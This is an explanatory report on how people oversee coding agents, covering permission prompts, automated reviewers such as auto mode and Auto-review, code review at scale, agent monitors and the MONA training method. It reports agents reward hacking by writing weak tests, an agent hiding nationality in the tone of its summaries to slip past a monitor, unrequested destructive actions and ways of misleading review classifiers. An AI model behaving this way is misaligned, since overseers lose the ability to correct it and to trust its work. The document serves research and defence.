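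Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be more careful with its permission prompts. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others. That difference could be due to chance. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny.

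Developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve actions without close review (70 per cent) than those who hadn't (43 per cent). This remained true after the researchers adjusted for how much each developer used agents. But developers who inspected line-by-line changes were less likely to approve destructive commands and changes to production settings without close review.

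### Testing people with a dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of how many dangerous commands people let through. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

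The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Claude Code's automated reviewer, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers blocked about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Anthropic's figures give this breakdown:

| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it |
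|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

A system that required approval from both a tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. Testers caught only 5 per cent of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15 per cent of those it blocked.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and lost nothing by approving a bad command. The billing engineer might do better, since they know the database and would have to deal with the damage. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous, both of which should have made them more likely to refuse. Fatigue may not fully explain the fall after 50 prompts, since people who click quickly also get through more prompts. The test also couldn't show how often either reviewer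 would block a harmless command.

People did much better in a smaller independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60 per cent of those seven. They had only 18 prompts to answer, and the prompts described the actions in plain language.

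In a second group, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked 54 per cent of those seven. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 therefore didn't make people noticeably more careful, although 18 may be too few to cause much fatigue. A third group wrote standing rules beforehand and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

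Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Of the participants asked to allow a call to the airport to confirm the flight, more than 80 per cent in each group agreed, and a real user might welcome such a call. The experiment counts these approvals as failures because the call wasn't part of the task.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

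These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety system flags. Suppose people use both modes equally and each mode produces 24 seriously harmful sessions. If the system flags 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, the rates will be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, even though the two modes did equal harm.

Users also choose their mode, and Anthropic recommends Manual mode for sensitive work, where a mistake may be more likely to damage a live system. Accounts that share data may also differ from those that don't. The comparison is consistent with the tester study, but it can't show that auto mode caused the lower rate.

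### How auto mode decides

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August. It still checks actions before they run, but a model decides instead of the user. Reading and searching files need no check. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead without one, because the user can review them later through version control. The harness ignores very broad allow-rules, such as the one for Python, and sends most other actions to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to block them.

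The classifier has two stages. In the first, the model outputs a one-word verdict, with a bias towards blocking. If it detects no danger, the action runs. Otherwise, the model processes the same material again, this time reasoning before it outputs a final decision.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This keeps the agent's explanations from swaying the classifier toward a bad decision, and it protects the classifier from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. But it also leaves the classifier without some facts, such as whether the agent looked up or made up the name of a job it proposes to cancel.

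In March, Anthropic reported the classifier's false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its false-negative rate, which is the share of dangerous actions it allows.

| | Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real actions | Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real cases of overreach | Dangerous actions missed, out of 1,000 artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
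| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Out of 1,000 harmless actions, the first stage alone would block 85 and the two stages together would block 4. But the two stages together also let through about two and a half times as many real cases of overreach as the first stage alone. Anthropic could have sent the actions the first stage flagged to a person instead, but that would have brought back many of the permission prompts. The second stage therefore mainly helps the agent work without interruption.

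With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the code's shared history. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a miss rate of 81 per cent on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, which they describe as a different workload and not a contradiction of Anthropic's figures.

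Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, supplied artificial attacks and suggested improvements, the classifier's miss rate on those attacks and a hidden set fell from 12 to 7 per cent. In a separate evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode.

A block doesn't usually stop the run. The agent receives the classifier's reason for the block, then looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If the agent is running without an interface, the harness ends the run instead, because nobody is there to approve actions.

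### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex has a similar feature, Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The agent works freely inside its sandbox, and a separate agent reviews requests to act outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Auto-review approved the request | 713 |
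| Auto-review refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Auto-review refused, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, all 720 requests to leave the sandbox would have interrupted someone. The ratio will vary with the sandbox and the work.

Suppose the billing job takes 1,000 actions in the same proportions. With manual approval, the engineer would see about 72 prompts, and the requests to switch the service and delete the old database would be among the last. At that stage of a session, the testers in Anthropic's study blocked about one dangerous command in 20. With Auto-review, the engineer would usually see no prompts.

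Auto-review probably wouldn't stop the deletion either. It considers the user's intent and can approve risky actions the user has explicitly requested. The engineer approved a plan that included deleting the database. Auto-review may also have no way to learn that the finance department still uses the database. The engineer might not know either, but could ask before answering a prompt.

The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. In tests on artificial cases of overreach, Auto-review missed 9.7 per cent. This rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17 per cent because the two companies used different cases.

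Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security. People and AI systems testing it found ways to mislead it into approving commands. It also isn't designed to catch a model that is hiding its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't review actions.

### Better detection, but a different decision-maker

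If the aim is to catch dangerous commands, there is a strong case for replacing the prompts with an automated reviewer. A person who approves 86 per cent of prompts has little practical control, even with the power to refuse every one, and an automated reviewer doesn't get tired as the job goes on. The reviewer's safety advantage is even greater when the alternative is a rule that allows every Python command, or no checks at all.

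Auto mode also lets the agent work longer without supervision. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans produce about 25 per cent more pull requests. Auto mode may not be the cause, since developers who already give agents more work may be more likely to adopt it. The figure also doesn't measure whether the pull requests were worth merging.

The objection to replacing permission prompts with software is that an engineer who answers a prompt decides whether the company wants the action, as well as whether it is dangerous. A model can recognise a destructive command better than a tired person can, but it has to infer consent from what the user has already said, and the user may have changed their mind since. Most of the auto mode mistakes that Anthropic examined were errors in inferring consent.

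Automated review also changes who sets the limits. Anthropic decided how many missed dangers to accept in exchange for fewer interruptions, though users can add their own rules. A weakness in a default reviewer can affect everyone who uses it, rather than the single project affected by one engineer's mistake. Anthropic can also correct that weakness for everyone at once, which it can't do when users stop paying attention to prompts.

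Users may not know when a model is deciding for them. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could barely control. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even when set to "Needs approval". The researchers found no way to prevent this except by blocking the tool.

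The makers of automated review don't recommend it for everything. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". In August, it still advised users to review Claude's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to production systems. This advice seems to conflict with its finding that people block so few dangerous commands, but the testers were answering a stream of routine prompts. An engineer who gets two prompts in 16 hours and knows what each will change may review them more carefully, though Yan's results are a reason not to assume so.

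The billing company can combine the two approaches. Claude Code lets users write a rule that always requires a prompt for certain commands, even in auto mode. The company could use such rules for the switch and the deletion, and leave the rest to the automated reviewer. The prompt for the deletion should list the systems that still read the old database and include whether a backup exists, so the engineer has something to check.

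A rule that recognises a command by its text can miss the same action inside a script. Simon Willison, an independent developer, agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts but prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. On the billing job, the company could withhold the password for deleting the old database until the engineer has approved the deletion. The agent couldn't delete it before then, even if the automated reviewer made a mistake.

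## Pull requests and sprint reviews: people judging finished work

At hour 14 of the billing move, the agent opens a pull request. The engineer sees the diff, which marks every line the agent added or removed, along with the agent's description of the work, the test results and any comments from an automated reviewer. The engineer can merge the changes or send them back for fixes if, for example, the copying script rounds foreign invoices wrongly. They can also close the pull request and stop the work, or redirect the agent, for instance by asking it to move customers in ten groups instead of all at once.

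At the sprint review, the engineer, the finance department and the Product Owner look at the working service instead of the diff. Suppose finance mentions that the company will sell its Swiss subsidiary in January, and the agent's next three pull requests were going to improve Swiss invoices. An engineer reviewing them one at a time might have had no reason to reject any, but the people at the meeting can cancel all three.

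### More changes than people can read

If agents produce *A* changes a day and people can read *R* of them with care, people check at most *R*/*A* of the work. Anthropic merged about 2,500 changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day in September (Anthropic, 2026). If its staff had just enough capacity to read all of May's changes, and that capacity stayed the same, they could read 8.3 per cent of September's. The September figure seems to describe the busiest days. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes a company chart that shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on the 9th. At 17,000 a day, staff could read 15 per cent of the changes.

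An old study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco gives a rough idea of *R*. Reviewers missed many more defects when they read faster than about 500 lines an hour, according to Cortex's *A practical guide to risk-based code review*. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) found a median of 71 lines in the infrastructure pull requests written by people. If Anthropic's changes were all that size, reading 30,000 of them at 500 lines an hour would take 4,260 hours, a full day's work for more than 500 people. The true figure could be higher, because a few very large changes pull the average above the median.

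Changes are also getting longer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the lines of code per change at Meta roughly doubled in a year and the number of changes per developer rose by 51 per cent, which means about three times as much code per developer. Meta attributes more than 80 per cent of the rise in the number of changes to agents. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

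A company can nominally keep reviewing everything if people read less carefully, much as users do when they face a stream of permission prompts. A survey by LeadDev, which publishes for engineering managers, suggests that many companies do this. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that 82 per cent of respondents said people still check all or most of the AI's code by hand before merging it. But 58 per cent said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11 per cent mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 18 per cent said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how far the effects of a change could spread.

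Of the 377 engineers and engineering leaders surveyed in the United States and Europe, 45 per cent named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells automated code review and benefits from that finding. The answers are also respondents' opinions about their own workplaces. Only 22 per cent said their organisations track defects that reach production, so most respondents probably couldn't say whether weaker review had let more defects through.

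### How developers review agents' code

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers for Microsoft and found four forms of oversight:

- **A priori control:** developers set limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task.
- **Co-planning:** they draft a plan with the agent and divide the task into smaller pieces.
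- **Real-time monitoring:** they watch the agent work and step in if necessary.
- **Post hoc review:** they check and correct the result.

The developers rarely monitored agents in real time. They talked most about reviewing the result, which they found difficult because they hadn't written the code. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size. They also felt they had to review everything again after each correction, in case the agent had changed something else. An engineer who reviews a 400-line change in full, and again after each of three rounds of corrections, reads 1,600 lines.

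To save time, some developers treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that if people could guarantee the tests, nobody would need to look at the code at all. That condition is hard to meet, since the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the changes that passed tests. Others skimmed the agent's summary for anything odd, or assumed that the agent had followed its plan. Developers tended to trust the agent more on subjects they knew less about. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

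One developer avoided these shortcuts and read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on the developer knowing exactly how the code worked. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at the same company as the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when developers mostly gave agents small tasks, and Dhanorkar and colleagues expect monitoring and review to matter more on longer ones.

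### What public pull requests show

Agents' pull requests are less likely to be merged than people's, but the code may not be the only reason. *Merged, Not Measured* compared performance fixes in five open-source projects, which merged 41 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 80 per cent of people's. In one of them, Airbyte, other people had approved 72 of the agents' 169 pull requests and only 17 of the 162 from people. The human authors merged 136 of their 145 unapproved pull requests themselves, while only 8 of the agents' 97 unapproved pull requests were merged. Airbyte held agents to a checkpoint that people could skip, so we can't tell from the merge rates whose code was better.

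Findings differ on how much people review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests several times faster than people's, with less discussion. In mid-2025, over half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14 per cent, the same as for people's work. But the paper also cites a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both findings could be true, since a project can require a review for every change while each reviewer reads less of it.

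The result also depends on who counts as a reviewer. Agents' pull requests get more independent review than people's if the developer who gave the agent its task counts as independent, but less if that developer counts as the author. The result may also depend on whether all pull requests are counted or only merged ones. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 71 per cent of agents' pull requests had a recorded review, but more than half of those were reviewed only by agents, leaving about 30 per cent with a recorded human review. About a quarter of the human comments were commands to an agent. Some people may also have read the code without leaving a comment.

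### Automated code review

OpenAI has a model review every pull request in the company. The model can search the whole repository and run the code, while most earlier automated reviewers saw little more than the diff (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*). With this access, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. On the billing job, a diff might show that the agent had renamed a field, but only a search of the repository would find the tax report that still used the old name.

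A reviewer's precision is the share of its comments that are correct, and its recall is the share of real problems that it finds. OpenAI gave up some recall for precision, because developers ignore a reviewer that often raises false alarms. It wants comments that maximise this value:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment has a 20 per cent chance of being correct, takes 10 minutes to check and wastes another 5 if it is wrong. If the fault would take an hour to repair later, the expected time saved is 12 − 10 − 4, or −2 minutes, so the reviewer should leave the comment out. If the fault would charge customers twice and take 100 hours to sort out, the same comment would save almost 20 hours on average. A reviewer set up for ordinary changes may therefore leave out too many useful comments on the billing service. OpenAI lets each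 project adjust the balance between missed faults and false alarms with its own instructions.

The reviewer commented on 36 per cent of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely in OpenAI's cloud service. Authors changed the code in response to 46 per cent of those comments, compared with 53 per cent of comments on people's pull requests. These rates give some indication of precision, though an author may also act on a mistaken comment, and they don't measure how many problems the reviewer missed. The reviewer and the author were the same underlying model, and when OpenAI cut the reviewer's computing budget, the share of known bugs it found fell faster for the model's code than for people's. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

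Automated reviewers have since become more common, and agents increasingly respond to their comments. Anthropic runs its own reviewer on nearly every pull request. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 per cent. On the Claude Code team, an agent commonly fixes the problems before the author returns (Osmani, 2026, *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*). If one agent comments and another changes the code, the share of comments acted on no longer shows that a person found them useful.

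The exchange can also go on for a long time. One of the team's pull requests went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and the reviewer now stops after three and asks the author to rethink the change. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a developer's commentary on the team's process, paddo (2026) objects that every reviewer is Claude, so they may all miss the same bugs. In paddo's own projects, other companies' models did 51 reviews of code that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of those reviews found a serious bug. Trying a second model takes little effort, but paddo admits that the evidence for it is weak. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, Claude judged which findings were real, and some of the bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews.

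### Finding the decisions that need a person

People could review more work if they read only the decisions that mattered. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model can identify those decisions. Its benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three sets of 100 examples each.

| Set | What the monitor receives | What it has to find |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | A working program and a task description with several requirements deleted | What the program does that the description no longer specifies |
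| SilentSwap | A full description and a program in which the researchers changed five behaviours | The changed behaviours, none of which fails the existing tests |
| FeedbackTrace | The record of a real coding session, cut off just before the user objected to something | The decision that the user objected to |

SilentSwap shows that a program can pass its tests without meeting its written requirements. It contains 500 departures from those requirements, and the programs' own tests caught none of them. FeedbackTrace covers the kind of mistake an agent makes when it tidies up at the end of a session and deletes saved data that the user wanted to keep.

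The researchers also developed a way to organise the evidence for the monitor, called the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph:

1. A program divides the code or the session record into small pieces of evidence and notes where each one came from.
2. It combines the pieces into behaviours. In a session, a behaviour consists of a request, the agent's action and its response. In code, it consists of a condition, an operation and a result.
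3. It groups related behaviours and records the links between the groups.
4. A language model reads the parts that bear on the task and reports the decisions a person should check, with the evidence for each.

The first three steps use no AI model, so the agent's choices reach the monitor without another model's summary in between.

Eight models served as monitors. On the real sessions, they identified at least one correct piece of evidence in 34 to 55 per cent of cases from the plain record, and in 37 to 61 per cent with the graph. Longer records were harder, and for three of the models the average without the graph fell from 67 per cent on the shortest third of sessions to 42 per cent on the longest. The graph helped at every length, but even the longer sessions were much smaller than a project that runs for days.

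On SilentSwap, the graph raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the changed code from 0.46 to 0.67, but its score for explaining what had changed stayed at 0.60. That might be acceptable to an engineer who knows the billing service and may only need to see the right 20 lines.

Sun and colleagues also built the graph into Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In one, test data had leaked into the training data and made a result look better than it was. Codex didn't mention this on its own, but with the graph it reported the leak and kept the earlier result. Five selected cases can show only that the method is usable. The real sessions are limited because users had noticed and objected to every decision the monitor had to find. Decisions that nobody notices may be harder to find, and those are the ones an overseer most needs a monitor to catch.

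### Ranking and sampling

Several companies now use software to decide which changes people read. At Vercel, which hosts websites, a model labels each pull request as high or low risk. According to Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, changes to payments, authentication, data integrity, security and infrastructure always go to a person, while documentation, styling and most other changes can merge without human review. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a classifier that determines whether a change needs zero, one or two human approvers. Wang explains that the team aims for most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author.

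Meta gives the clearest figures on ranking changes by risk. Its risk score can, for example, flag 10 per cent of changes and catch 60 per cent of those that would cause an incident in production. Suppose a company merges 30,000 changes, of which 30 would cause an incident, and its staff can read 3,000. A random 3,000 would contain about 3 of the 30. The 3,000 with the highest risk scores would contain 18, if the score worked as well as in Meta's example. If reviewers recognised half of the bad changes they read, they would stop one or two with random sampling and nine with ranking, so most of the 30 would get through with either method.

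Random samples are better at catching repeated mistakes that a risk score misses. If an agent makes the same mistake in 22 changes, a 10 per cent sample has a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of them, even if the risk score rates them all as harmless. A random sample of the low-risk changes also shows how often the ranking is wrong. An agent can't influence which changes a random draw selects, but it could influence Vercel's classifier, which reads the title, description and diff, all of which a coding agent may have written. It could mislead the classifier unintentionally, for example by describing a change to how dates are displayed as styling when the billing service uses the same function to decide which invoices are overdue.

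The reported safety results are encouraging but hard to interpret. Meta's system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers reverted them a third as often. But the system selects changes for safety. If simple changes cause incidents one-fiftieth as often as complex ones, a system that accepts only simple changes would get this result even if its review added nothing.

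On the Claude Code team, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September 2026, and the share that the team had to reverse fell by more than 40 per cent. If merges had exactly doubled and that share had fallen by exactly 40 per cent, total reversals would have risen by 20 per cent. The models also improved over those months, so the review process may not have caused the fall in the reversal rate. That rate also excludes faults that nobody noticed.

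When people review a change matters as much as what they choose to read. Meta lets some low-risk changes written by people go live immediately and has someone review them later. Its automated changes wait for a set period during which a person can reject them, but this is a human checkpoint only if someone looks at them. Reading a sample of changes after they merge can improve the rules for later changes, but it can't stop those that are already live.

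With ranking and sampling, people therefore control the rules more than each change. They decide which code always needs a person, and they can cut off a source of bad changes. At Meta, if an automated change causes an incident, other changes produced from the same set of instructions can no longer skip human review. This protects the company from later changes of the same kind, but only after one has done harm. The billing move is too risky to depend on this. Vercel would send it to a person because it affects payments, and paddo lists billing among the areas where the Claude Code team always requires human review.

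### Reviewing the direction of a project

Code review has also taught developers how their software fits together, as a side effect of reading one another's changes (Osmani, *Agentic Code Review*, 2026). They lose some of this when software does most of the reading. The Claude Code team now says that nobody has a complete mental model of its codebase, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

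A sprint review can still work in these conditions, because the finance department doesn't need to read code to see that a report lacks a column. The meeting also takes about as long whether the team merged 100 changes or 1,200. But more work now depends on each decision. If output grows twelvefold, a team heading in the wrong direction for two weeks builds as much unwanted software as it used to build in 24 weeks. To keep the amount of work at risk the same as before, it would have to hold reviews more than once a day. Few stakeholders would agree to that, and it may not be worth it, since code that an agent wrote is less of a loss to throw away.

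Researchers have published many studies of agents' pull requests, but a controlled study of sprint reviews with agents may not exist. Such a study could give similar teams the same agents and the same list of work, have only half of them hold reviews with stakeholders, and later ask customers which products they would use. Tests alone wouldn't be enough, because a product can pass every test and still be the wrong one to build. It may also be hard to find a standard meeting to study. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* leaves each small team to decide how to run planning meetings, if it has any.

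People may be starting to do some of the sprint review's work in pull requests. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* advises people to leave routine checks to software and consider whether a change "does what the plan intended" and whether its risk is acceptable. This is a better use of an engineer's time than looking for typos, but the engineer still takes the plan as given. If the company removed people from its sprint reviews, the agent could keep improving Swiss invoices until January with every pull request matching the plan.

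## Scalable oversight proposals that check work step by step

An engineer can misjudge a change even with plenty of time to read it. The billing agent may use a method the engineer has never seen, or make a choice whose effects depend on thousands of other lines. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the general problem as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task needs. Researchers call methods for doing this scalable oversight. In an early experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did much better than both the assistant alone and their own earlier attempts without it.

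Most proposals divide the work, or have models explain or debate it, so that a person can judge each part. Commits and plan approvals already divide the billing move into such parts. Many proposals also train the model on these judgements, so a person's opinion of one step can change how the agent behaves on every later project.

### Supervising the steps or the result

Companies train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Outcome supervision scores only the final result, while process supervision scores each step.

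In 2022 Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant, argued for supervising the steps of an AI's work. They gave the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had seen similar telescopes succeed. Supervising steps would let people use AI where results arrive too late to learn from, as with forecasts over decades, and it would leave the AI no measure of success to game. But Stuhlmüller and Byun also expected strong pressure to train whole systems on their final scores, because doing so nearly always raises those scores. The parts may then stop doing jobs that people can understand.

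One reader of Ought's essay replied that people might do better to spend their limited time specifying the result. The billing engineer has the same choice and could spend a day either improving Test B or reading the stages.

Early experiments used school mathematics, where researchers could check both the answer and the working. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found that models that learned from final answers got 23.5 per cent of the problems wrong, close to the 22.3 per cent for models that imitated people's worked solutions. They found a larger difference in the working. Among correct final answers, 12.4 per cent of those from the best model trained directly on answers alone had a mistake in the steps, compared with 3.8 per cent for the best method that used people's judgements of steps. The human graders often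 disagreed, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

A billing agent can also get the right result for the wrong reasons. If its copying script loses both a charge and the refund that cancelled it, the customer's balance still matches and Test A passes.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, moved to harder problems and had people label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. They trained one model to judge steps and another to predict whether the final answer was right, then used each to pick the best of many attempts. The step model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, so ten steps rated at 95 per cent each gave a score of 60 per cent. It picked a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of the problems in a 500-problem test. On recent exam questions in mathematics and science, it got 72.9 per cent right, compared with 63.8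 per cent for the final-answer model.

In a simulation, labels were about 2.6 times as useful when most of them went to wrong solutions that looked convincing. Code review may likewise benefit from having people check changes that look sound, whereas companies tend to send them the ones that already look risky.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. Their models were weak by current standards, and Lightman and colleagues used the step judge only to choose between solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

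DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried rewarding individual reasoning steps early in the development of its R1 model but gave up. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company struggled to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. DeepSeek also concluded that a model trained to score steps would lead to reward hacking, in which an AI earns high scores without doing what its designers wanted. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports reward hacking with a model that scored answers for helpfulness. For the first version of R1, DeepSeek used fixed rules that checked the answer and its format.

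Interest in checking individual steps returned with long agent tasks, because a single pass or fail after hundreds of actions shows little about which actions helped. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes nearly all the later work as attempts to score steps without paying people to label them. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) has a model score a coding agent's steps against a rubric. *SWE-MILE* (2026) mentions a system that learned to score actions from simple signs, such as which files the agent opened and whether it repeated itself. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) predicts the agent's chance of eventual success and rewards each action according to how it changes that chance. If finishing the copying script raises the predicted chance from 60 to 75 per cent, the agent earns credit for the 15-point increase.

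*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that in agent tasks it is rarely clear whether a single action was correct. This is a practical reason to score each step by the predicted chance of success instead. But such a reward is still outcome supervision, spread over more steps. An agent would also earn credit for weakening the acceptance test, because that would raise its predicted chance of passing. These rewards may train better agents, but they don't give anyone a chance to object to a step.

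### MONA: approval without later rewards

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes rewarding an agent's steps without counting their later results. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, where an agent earns a high score through a combination of steps that wouldn't be enough on their own.

Let *s*ᵢ be the situation at step *i*, *a*ᵢ the agent's action and *r* the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose actions that maximise

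*r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + E[Σ *γ*^(*j*−*i*) *r*(*s*ⱼ, *a*ⱼ)]

where the sum covers every later step *j* up to the end of the task, E means the expected value, and *γ* is a number no greater than 1 that can give distant rewards less weight. MONA drops the sum and maximises

*r*ᴵ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + *r*ᴬ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

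In the test-driven development experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash agent solved small programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, and another copy of the model scored them for being valid and correct, but not for how well they covered the problem. The agent then wrote a program, and its reward depended mainly on how many of its own tests the program passed. The test score counted a tenth as much as the program score. The researchers kept another 10 to 20 good tests for each problem out of training and used them to measure whether the programs worked.

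One problem asks for a program that decides whether a triangle is isosceles. If the agent uses only isosceles triangles in its tests, every test is correct, but a program that always answers "True" passes them all. These illustrative scores show how each method would treat that choice:

| Triangles in the agent's tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Ordinary training: value of writing these tests | MONA: value of writing these tests |
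|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isosceles only | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Both kinds | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training rewards the weak tests more because they make the next step easy. MONA rewards the two sets equally, so the agent has no incentive to favour the weak ones.

Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with each method. Ordinary training produced agents that wrote correct but overly simple tests, scored highly on them, and did badly on the researchers' own tests. MONA's agents scored lower in training but wrote better programs. Both methods used the same scores from the same judge, so better supervision can't explain the difference. The setting was artificial because the researchers had instructed the model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

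Another of their experiments shows that an agent can learn to get past a monitor. The agent had to summarise each loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, which predicted the correct decision every time in the invented data. With ordinary training, the agent learned to describe otherwise identical applicants more or less favourably according to nationality, and then to use the tone of the summary in its decision. The monitor rarely objected. The agent trained with MONA didn't learn to do this, and its decisions were about as good as they could be without using nationality.

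MONA sacrifices some ability because an agent can't easily learn a strategy that looks wrong to the overseer at first, even if it is brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues cite Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in a famous match and which top players initially mistook for a blunder. MONA also can't prevent a hack that fits within one step. In the programming experiment, the agent could still write a program that recognised each test and returned a stored answer. Someone also has to make the steps small enough to evaluate, which may be difficult if the agent is far more capable than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and proposed it for much stronger ones.

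The approval must also come from judgement rather than results. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen model completed the decision from the agent's summary, and the researchers used the outcome as the approval. The agent again hid nationality in the summary's tone. An engineer on the billing move who approves the copying script only because the final balances matched is giving the same kind of approval, and the company would lose MONA's protection by training on it.

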